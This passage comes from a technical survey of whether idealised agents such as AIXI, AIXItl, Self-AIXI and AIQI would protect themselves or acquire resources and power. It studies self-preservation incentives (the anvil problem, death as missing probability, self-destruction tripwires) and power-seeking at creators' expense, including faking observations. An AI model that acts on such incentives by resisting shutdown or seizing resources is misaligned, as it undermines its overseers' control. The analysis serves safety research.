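Cohen and colleagues turned this worry into a theorem. It assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to rewards that stay close to the maximum for ever. In such an environment, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause or undergo that event or permanently lose access to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. They compare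 the second outcome to a mental hospital keeping pens away from its patients, because anyone with normal abilities has the means to harm themselves.

The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Take any plan that a program can carry out, and suppose the agent has tried it a thousand times without success. Some computable environment matches everything so far but gives full reward for ever after attempt 1,001.
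2. An agent that is optimal in the long run in every computable environment can't ignore this one. The same holds after attempt 1,001, so the agent goes on trying the plan for ever, as long as the occasion for it keeps coming up.
3. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, its luck runs out. With a 1 per cent risk per attempt, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7 per cent.

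A slightly weaker version of the result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, and Cohen and colleagues say the conclusion applies to all existing designs even if there is a heaven. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't jump, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

The theorem holds for any event, including the agent coming to control more than some amount of resources, however large. If the opportunity keeps recurring, an agent that explores this much will eventually take it, unless it is destroyed first. It would do so even if resources brought no reward, because it tries everything. For the same reason, it would at some point give everything away if it could.

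The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. It may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable. The same caution lets a bad prior go uncorrected, so an agent that has to find everything out for itself can't be safe from both the dangers of exploring and those of a bad prior. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It has a performance guarantee similar to BoMAI's but doesn't limit its planning to short episodes. In a simple simulated world with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

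## Does AIXI have a reason to protect or enlarge the machine it runs on?

An agent that tries everything may eventually destroy itself, but AIXI can't, because by definition its calculation takes place outside the environment. The calculation finishes instantly, however long it is, and nothing inside the environment can interrupt it. The environment can send AIXI low rewards, but it can't change how AIXI chooses its next action.

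In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call an agent like AIXI dualistic and compare it to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei presses buttons and watches the screen. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. Emmy, another character, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an exact model of it. She is also made of the same parts as the rest of it, so she can improve herself and the world can damage her. Any real machine would be in Emmy's position.

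### A bigger computer is worth nothing to AIXI

Bostrom's π calculator has a reason to acquire hardware because more hardware lets it compute more digits. If AIXI were rewarded for printing digits of π, it would already have all of them. Its formula takes the exact maximum over all plans and the exact average over all programs, so a faster machine would not change any value in it. If Δ is extra computing power for AIXI's own reasoning, V(R + Δ) equals V(R). AIXI therefore has no reason to want more of this resource, and even the weakest of the three claims fails for it. AIXI would refuse an upgrade that reduced its reward by a thousandth of a point. A computable agent can have a reason to want more computing power because its supply is limited.

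Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that a machine built literally to AIXI's definition would compute forever and never take an action.

AIXI may still want computers as tools. It takes only one action per cycle, so a second robot working elsewhere could earn reward that AIXI couldn't earn alone. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain. He thinks it would probably replicate if it believed that clones would help it reach its goals, and would probably improve itself because this helps to increase reward. Self-improvement is plausible for its arms, batteries and cameras, but its reasoning cannot be improved. Dualism therefore removes the reason to enlarge the machine AIXI runs on, but not the ordinary reasons for wanting steel, energy or other machines.

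### The anvil problem

Suppose that AIXI controls a robot, and that the computer choosing its actions sits in the robot's head. AIXI has no correct hypothesis about that computer. Its hypotheses are all computable programs, which cannot reproduce AIXI's own incomputable calculation. Each program also takes AIXI's actions as input, so none can represent those actions as coming from a machine in the world. AIXI might therefore drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, which critics call the anvil problem.

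A common reply is that AIXI could learn to avoid death without understanding it. Its trainers could lower its reward whenever it came close to something dangerous, much as pain teaches children. Bensinger (2014) examines this reply in *The Problem with AIXI*, a mock dialogue. AIXI generalises extremely well, so after being punished for approaching eight dangerous things, it should recognise a ninth. But it is too late to punish AIXI once it has dropped an anvil on its own machine and destroyed it. AIXI can learn only from punishments it survives, and Bensinger objects that these teach it to fear only small, temporary losses.

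AIXI's choice depends heavily on whether it expects a loss to be temporary or permanent. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 0.5 per step and has 1,000 steps left. AIXI assigns probability p to the hypothesis that dropping the anvil leads to a reward of 1 in every step, and probability 1 − p to the hypothesis that the anvil only does damage.

- If AIXI expects the damage to lose it one step's reward, dropping the anvil is worth 1,000p + 499.5(1 − p), compared with 500 for leaving it alone. AIXI drops it if p is above about one in a thousand.
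- If AIXI expects the damage to end all reward, dropping the anvil is worth 1,000p. AIXI drops it only if p is above one half.

AIXI can therefore behave sensibly without any concept of its own death, as long as it expects the reward to stay at zero afterwards.

Bensinger doubts that AIXI would come to expect its own death. A program that reproduces the past and then sends a new "death" signal forever is longer than one that reproduces the past and carries on as before, so AIXI gives it less weight at the outset. He compares AIXI to someone whose toaster has burned and cut them in implausible ways all morning, but who still wouldn't conclude that the next attempt to make toast will end the universe.

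This is a good argument against a program that adds a death signal to an otherwise unchanged world, but it is weaker against one that describes how the robot's camera and reward receiver work. The physical laws that explain a cracked lens also imply that a crushed camera sends no picture and a crushed receiver passes on no reward. The program therefore needs little or no extra code to predict permanent loss, although AIXI has to learn enough about those laws before it tries dropping the anvil on itself.

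AIXI could also get more direct evidence if it ran on several machines in different places, as one commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* imagines. Each time it lost a machine, it would find that it could no longer see or act there, which would give it a reason to protect the others. With only one machine, it has to reason by analogy, and Bensinger argues that it lacks the analogy people rely on most. People see others die and infer that they will die too, because they are built alike. AIXI can't make this inference because it can't count itself among the things its programs describe. It might even conclude, as some believers in an afterlife do, that damage to its body limits it but that the body's destruction would free it.

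Hutter similarly says that whether his robot would commit suicide probably depends on whether its upbringing has led it to expect heaven or hell. In both *One Decade* and *Can Intelligence Explode?*, he leaves open whether an agent can learn self-preservation or needs some of it from the start.

Cole Wyeth, who later worked with Hutter on these questions, reports in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI* that Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. Hutter thinks an AIXI controlling a robot would see its own actions through the robot's camera, as people see their own hand holding a pen, and would build a model of its hardware. Wyeth adds that the model might leave out the part that produces and stores AIXI's actions, which is the computer in the robot's head. If Hutter is right, AIXI would have reason to guard the robot's body, and this would protect the computer mainly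 because the computer is inside it.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI's mathematics does contain something that could represent death. Some programs run for ever without producing another observation, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation therefore add up to less than one. If it gives "red" a probability of 0.6, "green" 0.3 and everything else zero, 0.1 is missing. This shortfall is the semimeasure loss. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter interpret it as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying in the next step:

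$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

Here h is the history, a is the action the agent has just taken, e is a possible observation and reward, and ν gives the probabilities. If no observation arrives, the agent has nothing to respond to and takes no further actions.

Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximiser treats such an ending exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0. Nobody has to specify that zero, because an interaction that has ended adds nothing to the total reward. Adding the same number to every reward normally changes no decisions, because it affects every option equally, but here it does because the value of death stays at zero.

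Suppose an agent knows its environment and has 100 steps left. It can do safe work at a reward of 0.6 per step, or take an action that kills it at once. The table shows what happens when its designers lower all the rewards by the same amount. The last column shows how much an agent would gain from a shield that removed a 10 per cent risk of dying before the first step, if it had no fatal action available and had to do the work.

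| Range of rewards | Reward per step | Total if it lives | Total if it dies at once | Choice | Gain from the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 60 | 0 | Lives | 6 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | Lives | 1 |
| −0.6 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.4 | −40 | 0 | Dies | −4 |

In the first row, the agent that has to work would give up as much as 6 points of reward to get the shield. In the last row, it would give up as much as 4 points to stop anyone from installing the shield. The work, the dangers and the agent's knowledge are the same in every row, so its reason to use resources on survival depends entirely on where its designers set zero on the reward scale.

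Martin and colleagues prove results for two extreme cases, both for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it, provided some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. They suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that a machine would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. If it had no way to die, it might gather resources to find one, since Omohundro's argument applies to this goal too.

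The agent's estimate of the danger can also be badly wrong, because AIXI learns only from the steps it survives. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to two worlds that are identical except that one has a 10 per cent chance of killing it at each step and the other is safe. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.9, and no observation can reverse this. After 50 steps, the odds against the dangerous world are about 194 to 1. AIXI then puts its chance of dying in the next step at about 0.05 per cent, even if the real figure is still 10 per cent. AIXI therefore grows certain that its actual course of action won't kill it, and if it has survived only by luck, it would give up far too little for protection.

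### Missing probability as ignorance

Martin and colleagues' results depend on treating the missing probability as the chance of death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that this probability tends to match a real chance of dying. It is missing because some programs stop producing output, which may have nothing to do with the destruction of the machine AIXI runs on.

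Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers every way of distributing this probability among the possible continuations and values each plan by its worst case. If rewards can be zero but never negative, the worst continuation is a reward of zero forever, so this method gives the same values as the death interpretation.

In other cases, the two interpretations can lead to opposite choices. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time there is a 50 per cent chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first reward counts at half its size, the second at a quarter, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If an ending means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. Under the ignorance interpretation, the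 agent values an ending by its worst possible continuation, which still earns 1 per step because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses action 2.

The ignorance interpretation also removes the effect of shifting the rewards. When the rewards lie between −1 and 0, the worst continuation over 100 steps is worth −100, so the agent prefers to live and receive −40. It prefers living by 60 points in every row of the table. An agent that seeks death under the other interpretation therefore tries to stay alive under this one, even though its probabilities are the same.

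Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst. AIXI could instead ignore the programs that have stopped producing output and scale up the probabilities from the rest until they add up to one. No probability would then be missing, and AIXI would have a reason to protect itself only if the remaining programs predicted low reward after damage.

The same paper also generalises AIXI to utility-based AIXI, which replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function that scores whole histories, including those that end. This agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the universal prior. The utility function must be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the score. Otherwise, there may be no best policy, because waiting one more step can always be better, as it was for Hutter's agent that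 never took its holiday.

Part of Wyeth and Hutter's motivation is that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose. They cite Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's 2022 paper for this claim and don't derive it themselves. Whether utility-based AIXI wants resources depends on its utility function. If the function gives a point, suitably discounted, each time the agent chooses "left", the agent needs only to keep choosing "left". If it gives a point for each ton of steel the agent observes, the agent may want steelworks, or a way to fake the observations.

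### Agents inside the world they act on

Other researchers have tried to put the agent into its environment. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares gives such an agent two tasks. It has to infer from its sensory data what kind of universe contains and computes it, and learn to achieve goals there.

Orseau and Ring go furthest. In their main model, the agent is a piece of data in the environment, and the environment itself runs the agent's program. The value of the agent is

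$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π at step t is the content of the agent's part of the world, and ρ gives the probability of each way the world might change it. The function u scores the result, and γ is the weight of that step. The formula has no separate symbol for actions, because an action is just another change in the world. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value among those within a fixed length limit.

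Unlike AIXI, this agent can predict and control changes to the device that runs it, so it has a reason to enlarge that device whenever a larger one would raise its expected utility. Orseau and Ring don't prove that it would do so, and their examples show that equally embedded agents can have different reasons to take up space, depending on their utility functions. They imagine an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. In one version, the agent scores 1 for as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the agent has to avoid them. If it found a permanently safe place, it would have no use for more of the grid. In another version, utility is the number of live cells in the entire grid, so the agent has a reason to fill as much of it as it can.

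An embedded agent may also be unable to calculate whether acquiring resources is worthwhile. It has to compare its expected reward if it acquires them with its expected reward if it doesn't. But an agent that can predict its own behaviour may already know that it will acquire them. The probability that it won't is then zero, and calculating its expected reward in that case means dividing by zero.

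Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong with an agent that can take either five dollars or ten. The agent searches for proofs about how much each choice would earn. It can find a valid proof that if it takes the ten, it earns nothing, and so it takes the five. The proved statement is true because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in standard logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true. An agent that reasoned like this could turn down useful resources, or acquire useless ones, because of a valid proof.

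Wyeth looked for a formal proof of the common claim that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, but couldn't find a solid one. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) therefore studies the most direct repair, called joint AIXI, which uses the universal prior to predict its own actions and its observations as a single sequence. The paper tests it in a world where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI can learn this rule because one of its short programs copies the action. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the rule. Its actions, as well as its observations, count as evidence about which program is true, and this can favour programs that get the rewards wrong.

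Scaling the probabilities to add up to one solves this problem for deterministic environments. The harmful sequences are also incomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce one. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it behaves well in practice, so their results don't support a prediction about resources either way.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which Benja Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. It gives the candidate programs access to a special oracle, so the agent can appear in its own hypotheses. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself.

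Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use the same kind of oracle for agents that live among other agents. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes that contain it, and predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The universal prior gives more weight to universes whose agents resemble one another, because one description can cover several agents. An agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. The paper's main results concern prediction and cooperation, and deriving resource acquisition is not one of its aims.

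How an agent reasons about its opponent can still affect a contest over resources. Suppose that two identical agents each decide whether to seize the other's energy. If neither does, each gets 3. If both do, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Agents that treat each other's choice as fixed do better by seizing, whatever that choice is, so both seize and get 1. An embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it compares getting 3 if neither seizes with getting 1 if both do, and leaves the energy alone. This reason for restraint disappears if the opponent reasons very differently, as a human opponent might.

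## What changes when the agent's computation is limited?

AIXI's calculation uses none of its resources, but a real machine has limited computing power and can only approximate that calculation. The machine may therefore miss plans that AIXI would find for acquiring resources. Unlike AIXI, it may also have a reason to acquire more computing power.

### Why no program can calculate AIXI's choices

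In their paper on AIXI's computability, Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI is incomputable for every reference machine.

1. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's action for every history. A second program could then contain a copy of the first and use it to work out what AIXI is about to do.
2. Let the second program be the environment. It gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what the copy predicts. Once the agent does anything else, it gives a reward of 1 in every later step.
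3. This environment is computable, so it starts with some weight w above zero. It never makes a wrong prediction, so its weight never falls below w.
4. AIXI always does what the copy predicts, so it earns nothing. It learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, and the value it expects from carrying on falls towards zero.
5. Doing something else is worth at least w. Once the expected value of carrying on falls below w, AIXI's best action is one that the copy didn't predict, which contradicts the first step.

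The difficulty comes mainly from the universal prior. If the agent knows its environment, and the environment always produces another observation, a program can find an action whose value is arbitrarily close to the best.

### How far beyond computation AIXI lies

Leike and Hutter also classify versions of AIXI by how hard they are to compute. At level 1, a program gives the answer and stops. At level 2, a program produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the answer, but nothing shows when it has settled. At levels 3 and 4, even this kind of approximation needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop, and level 4 needs a stronger oracle than level 3.

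| Version of the agent | Exactly the best action | An action close to the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, Hutter's original formula | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, corrected formula | 3 | 2 |
| An agent that knows its environment, which never ends | 2 | 1 |

These levels are upper limits. No version of AIXI is computable, but the other proven lower limits for AIXI apply only to particular reference machines.

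Finding exactly the best action is harder because of ties. If two actions are both worth 0.5, a program's estimates might be 0.499 and 0.501, then 0.5001 and 0.4999, and so on without ever showing that the values are equal. An agent that accepts any action close to the best can pick either one.

Hutter's original formula for an infinite horizon adds a level because it counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The agent picks the second action under the original formula and the first under the corrected formula, which counts every reward received.

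Hutter wrote in his 2003 overview that a program could eventually converge on AIXI's exact action, though far too slowly to be useful. Leike and Hutter guarantee convergence only to an action close to the best.

The argument that an agent would always seek more resources is weaker if the agent only needs an action close to the best. In the earlier example of an agent protecting its reward channel, 999 units of resources gave it an expected reward of 995 out of a possible 1,000. An agent that only has to come within 1 per cent of the maximum could stop there, whereas AIXI would pursue the remaining 5 points if it could get them without risk. But the approximate agent doesn't have to stop. Leike and Hutter also show that the permitted gap from the maximum can shrink towards zero over time without making the agent any harder to approximate, and the smaller gains would then matter again.

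### AIXItl and the cost of brute force

Hutter proposed a computable version, AIXItl, alongside AIXI. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per cycle. These programs are possible ways of acting, not possible environments. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate, a procedure that *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* calls a "best vote".

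A bad program could win this vote by overestimating its value, so AIXItl accepts a program only if it finds a proof that the program never does this. By AIXI's measure of value, AIXItl is at least as good as every program within the limits that has a short enough proof.

There are about 2ˡ programs of up to l bits, so each cycle takes time of order t × 2ˡ. If l is 100, only enough to store about twelve typed letters, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. If each may use a million operations, a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would take about 40 billion years to choose one action, roughly three times the age of the universe. A billion such computers working together would need about 40 years.

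AIXItl also has to search for the proofs before it starts. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) gives the search time as on the order of p² × 2ᵖ, where p is the maximum length of a proof in bits. For 100-bit proofs, the same supercomputer would need about 400 million years, and a useful proof would probably be much longer.

### What Monte Carlo AIXI did

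In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. They replaced AIXI's set of all programs with a much smaller set of models, each of which predicts the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. As in AIXI, simpler models get more weight. They also replaced the exhaustive search over plans with random sampling. The agent simulates a few hundred possible futures, concentrates on the promising ones and takes the action that looks best on average. During training it also takes some actions at random, less often as time goes on.

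Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small tasks without telling it the rules. The table shows its average reward per step on eight of them after training. Each task has its own reward scale, so the scores can't be compared across tasks.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Steps planned ahead in training | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | Find the right one of four cells that all look the same | 10 | 0.50 |
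| Cheese maze | Find cheese, seeing only the adjacent walls | 8 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Find out which of two doors hides gold and which a tiger | 5 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | The same, but stand up before opening a door | 4 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | Reach one corner without seeing its own position | 12 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 9 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 4 | 0.25 |
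| Kuhn poker | Play a three-card game against a theoretically optimal opponent | 2 | 0.06 |

With enough practice and computation, the agent came close to the best possible score on these tasks. In Kuhn poker, for example, the best possible average against that opponent is 1/18, or about 0.06. Veness and colleagues also tested a simpler planner, which treats every action after the first as random. It did about as well as the full agent on most tasks, but on the extended tiger task it scored −0.97, compared with the full agent's 3.97.

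In this task the agent can listen for the tiger only while sitting, and each report is right 85 per cent of the time. After two reports that agree, the indicated door has a 97 per cent chance of hiding the gold. If the agent stands up and opens that door, its expected reward is about 26, since gold brings 30 and the tiger −100. If it stands up and opens a door at random, its expected reward is −35. The simpler planner calculates rewards as if its later actions will be random, so it rates standing up as a mistake.

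The value of gathering resources depends on later decisions in the same way. An agent has reason to want more equipment only if it expects to use it well, so one that underestimates how good its future decisions will be may turn down equipment that AIXI would want.

None of the nine tasks lets the agent accumulate anything that would increase its later rewards. Even in Kuhn poker, winnings don't carry over to the next round. The ninth task, a version of the arcade game Pacman with a restricted view, comes a little closer because eating a pill gives Pacman temporary power over the ghosts chasing it. The agent learned to find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a pill. This is only weak evidence that limited agents overlook the benefits of power, since the agent was still improving with more practice and search.

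The agent's planning limit would also make it miss the value of many investments. If it plans 12 steps ahead, it sees no benefit in a machine that takes 20 steps to build. The theoretical guarantees of Veness and colleagues don't cover a struggle for resources either. The guarantee of near-best long-run reward assumes the agent can recover from every mistake, and an agent that loses such a struggle may never recover.

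### Self-AIXI and AIQI

Later designs replace most of the planning with prediction. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own behaviour. It keeps a weighted set of policies it might be following, uses them to predict what it will do later, and takes the action that looks best given those predictions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

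Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under further assumptions. One of these, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, is that Self-AIXI's set of policies contains the policy it follows. If the assumptions hold, Self-AIXI eventually earns about as much reward as AIXI would expect to earn in the same situation, and any argument about what AIXI needs to maximise reward also applies to Self-AIXI in the limit.

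Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that Self-AIXI would also seek power for its own sake. They measure power as empowerment, the amount of information that an agent's actions carry about what happens next. An agent with four possible actions can have two bits of empowerment if each action has a different result, but it has none if they all have the same result. They add a term to Self-AIXI's objective that penalises the gap between the agent's predictions of its own behaviour and the best policy. This gap shrinks to zero, and they conclude that the agent maximises empowerment.

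The conclusion doesn't follow from the paper's equations, which define an approximate measure of empowerment as the true empowerment minus the gap. Closing the gap makes the measure exact, but the true empowerment could be two bits or zero. An agent in a room with one door could close the gap without ever looking for a room with four doors. The original Self-AIXI doesn't contain the added term.

AIQI, which Kim and Lee introduced in 2026, predicts the total reward that will follow each available action, without modeling its environment or planning. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but at a fixed rate it picks one at random. It learns from the totals that followed its past actions, which arrive with a delay. If each total covers ten steps, at step 100 the latest total available is the one that began at step 90.

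Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value eventually comes within any chosen distance of the best value still achievable, if its set of candidate predictors includes the correct one. So if expansion would bring much more reward and remains possible, AIQI must eventually expand or find something nearly as good. AIXI, by contrast, can't guarantee a gap smaller than a quarter, on a scale from 0 to 1, in every computable environment.

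AIQI could take an extremely long time to complete a multi-step plan by chance. Suppose it has two actions and picks at random 10 per cent of the time, so that each action has at least a 5 per cent chance. If its predictions favour the other action at every step of a five-step plan, it completes the plan about once in 3.2 million attempts. For a 20-step plan, the chance is about one in 10²⁶. AIQI can do better if its experience with other actions helps it predict that the plan will work.

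Self-AIXI and AIQI are still idealised agents, though Kim and Lee report experiments with a computable approximation of AIQI. The theorems about them cover how much reward the agents earn, but not whether they gather resources to earn it.

### Why a limited agent may want more or less than AIXI

AIXI's score is an upper limit on average performance, and many different behaviors score below it. If AIXI would score 0.9 by expanding, one limited agent might score 0.6 without expanding, and another might score 0.6 by expanding badly.

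A limited agent can even be more inclined to expand than AIXI. In the earlier example with two possible worlds, expanding earned 6 in world A and nothing in world B, while staying earned 5 in both. If A takes 10 bits to describe and B takes 12, B has a fifth of the weight, so AIXI expects to earn only 4.8 by expanding and stays. An agent that can only consider descriptions of up to 11 bits doesn't consider B, so it expects to earn 6 by expanding and expands.

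The same limit can make an agent too cautious. Suppose B takes 10 bits and A takes 12, and expanding in A now earns 30. AIXI expands because a one-in-five chance of 30 is worth 6, but the limited agent considers only B and stays. Limits on computation therefore weaken the inference from AIXI to real agents, but they don't make real agents safe. Predicting what a limited agent will do requires knowing which possibilities it leaves out.

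### Computing power as a reason to acquire resources

With more computing power, a limited agent can consider more hypotheses, look further ahead and estimate rewards more accurately. In experiments by Veness and colleagues, playing near its best on the 4 × 4 grid required the agent to simulate 500 futures per decision, which took 0.3 seconds. On the tiger task, it needed 25,000, which took 10.6 seconds. Extra hardware would have helped with the tiger task but made little difference on the grid.

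More computing power can also lead an agent to seek other resources. If more hardware lets an agent plan 40 steps ahead instead of 12, a machine that takes 20 steps to build may become worth building. An agent that sought few resources could therefore seek more after an upgrade, without any change to its goal.

Genewein and colleagues list further advantages that grow with computing power, including a larger working memory and the ability to run more copies of a system. They also describe a scenario from Hutter's 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion. In it, digital minds living in a virtual world keep collecting computing resources from the physical world to support more minds and richer simulations.

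A limited agent might still want only a finite amount of computing power. With AIXItl's method, doubling the hardware adds only one bit to the length of the programs the agent can consider. Suppose an agent with 1,000 computers gains 1 point of total reward for each extra bit and gives up 0.0001 points for each extra computer. It gives up 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 points for the first four doublings. It would have to give up 1.6 points for the fifth, so it stops at 16,000 computers.

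Better methods would change these numbers. Genewein and colleagues note that just adding hardware to a brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from more efficient search. A clever agent might therefore improve its own software before buying hardware. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year, so an agent that can wait a year could run the same workload for a quarter of the price or less.

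An agent also has to recognise that more computing power would help it. AIXItl's limits t and l are part of its design, so on a faster machine it would choose the same actions, only sooner. An agent that plans as AIXI does assumes it will make the best possible choices later, whatever hardware it has, so it sees no benefit in upgrading its own reasoning.

Agents that learn from their own results could discover the benefit of better hardware by experience. Suppose a computable version of AIQI has had several hardware upgrades, and its average reward rose by 0.05 per step after each one. It could learn that asking for an upgrade leads to higher total reward, even if it doesn't model itself as running on a computer. This simpler design might then seek more hardware when the one that plans like AIXI doesn't.

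### Helpers that an agent can't control

The economist Joshua Gans describes a different reason for restraint in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). He models a world in which the strong can take everything from the weak. An AI that wants to make paperclips begins with no power, but it can use resources to become stronger and then take the resources of everyone weaker than itself. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI continues until it has everything.

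Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a helper that specialises in gaining power. Such a helper would become stronger than the paperclip AI and use all available resources, including its creator's, to gain still more power. The paperclip AI would foresee this and never switch the helper on. It could still use research helpers, because they wouldn't be able to take its resources. It would have to obtain any further resources by voluntary trade.

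Gans argues that the helper would keep gathering power even if the paperclip AI gave it the goal of handing over whatever it gained. The helper could never be certain that it had finished, so it would keep going in case it needed more. But he concedes that his argument fails if an AI can improve itself directly while keeping its original goal. The argument therefore doesn't apply to AIXI, which needs no helper to improve its reasoning.

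In Gans's model, the helper always takes everything. If the helper might instead be loyal, whether the first AI switches it on depends on how much that AI stands to gain. Suppose an AI can make 100 paperclips alone, a million with a loyal helper, and none if the helper betrays it. It would switch the helper on if the chance of loyalty were above one in 10,000. An agent that already earns 0.9 per step, out of a maximum of 1, would need a chance above 90 per cent. A cap on reward therefore makes Gans's argument much stronger.

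The agent's goal also determines whether it could trust a copy of itself. A copy of the paperclip AI would also want paperclips, so the two would have little reason to fight. But a copy of a reward-maximiser would want reward for itself, and might take energy from the original to protect its own reward channel. Gans's argument is therefore more convincing for agents with a goal like AIXI's than for the paperclip AI in his paper, as long as those agents need helpers.

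### AIXI as a limit in "From AGI to ASI"

In their 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, define AGI as a system about as intelligent as a typical person and ASI as one that outperforms large groups of experts at almost everything. They use AIXI as an upper limit on ASI and current trends to reason about ASI from below.

They also write that "a significant gap between today's AI practice and AIXI theory persists" and that AIXI theory hasn't been the main driver of modern AI. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which isn't a guide to building a modern combustion engine. They think someone may build ASI before anyone unifies the theory with practice.

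The closest link Genewein and colleagues describe is pretraining, the stage in which a large model learns to predict text and other data. Better prediction allows better compression, because likely data can be stored in fewer bits. An ideal code needs one bit to store a word that the model gives a probability of one half, and three bits for a word it gives a probability of one eighth. Solomonoff's theory describes the ideal predictor. Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining on a huge range of data can be viewed as approximating universal compression with limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale.

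This comparison covers only the part of AIXI that predicts. A predictor has no reward to maximise and no horizon, so the reasons for gathering resources discussed so far apply only when something uses its predictions to choose actions that gain later reward. Genewein and colleagues say that following AIXI's recipe would mean adding explicit planning and decision-making to the predictor. They leave open how far the software that turns today's models into agents already does this, and how far models learn to do it during further training with rewards.

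## Do the theorems on power-seeking apply to universal agents?

Several researchers have tried to prove that intelligent agents in general seek resources or power. Most of their theorems concern agents that know their environment, and some describe only what holds for most possible goals. AIXI doesn't know its environment and has a single goal, so the theorems don't automatically apply to it.

### Stripping regions the agent doesn't care about

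In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model the universe as a set of regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and some actions in a region are available only if the agent assigns resources there. A resource is therefore anything that unlocks further actions, including technology as well as energy and matter. The agent knows exactly how each region will respond. It scores the final state of each region and picks a plan with the highest total score.

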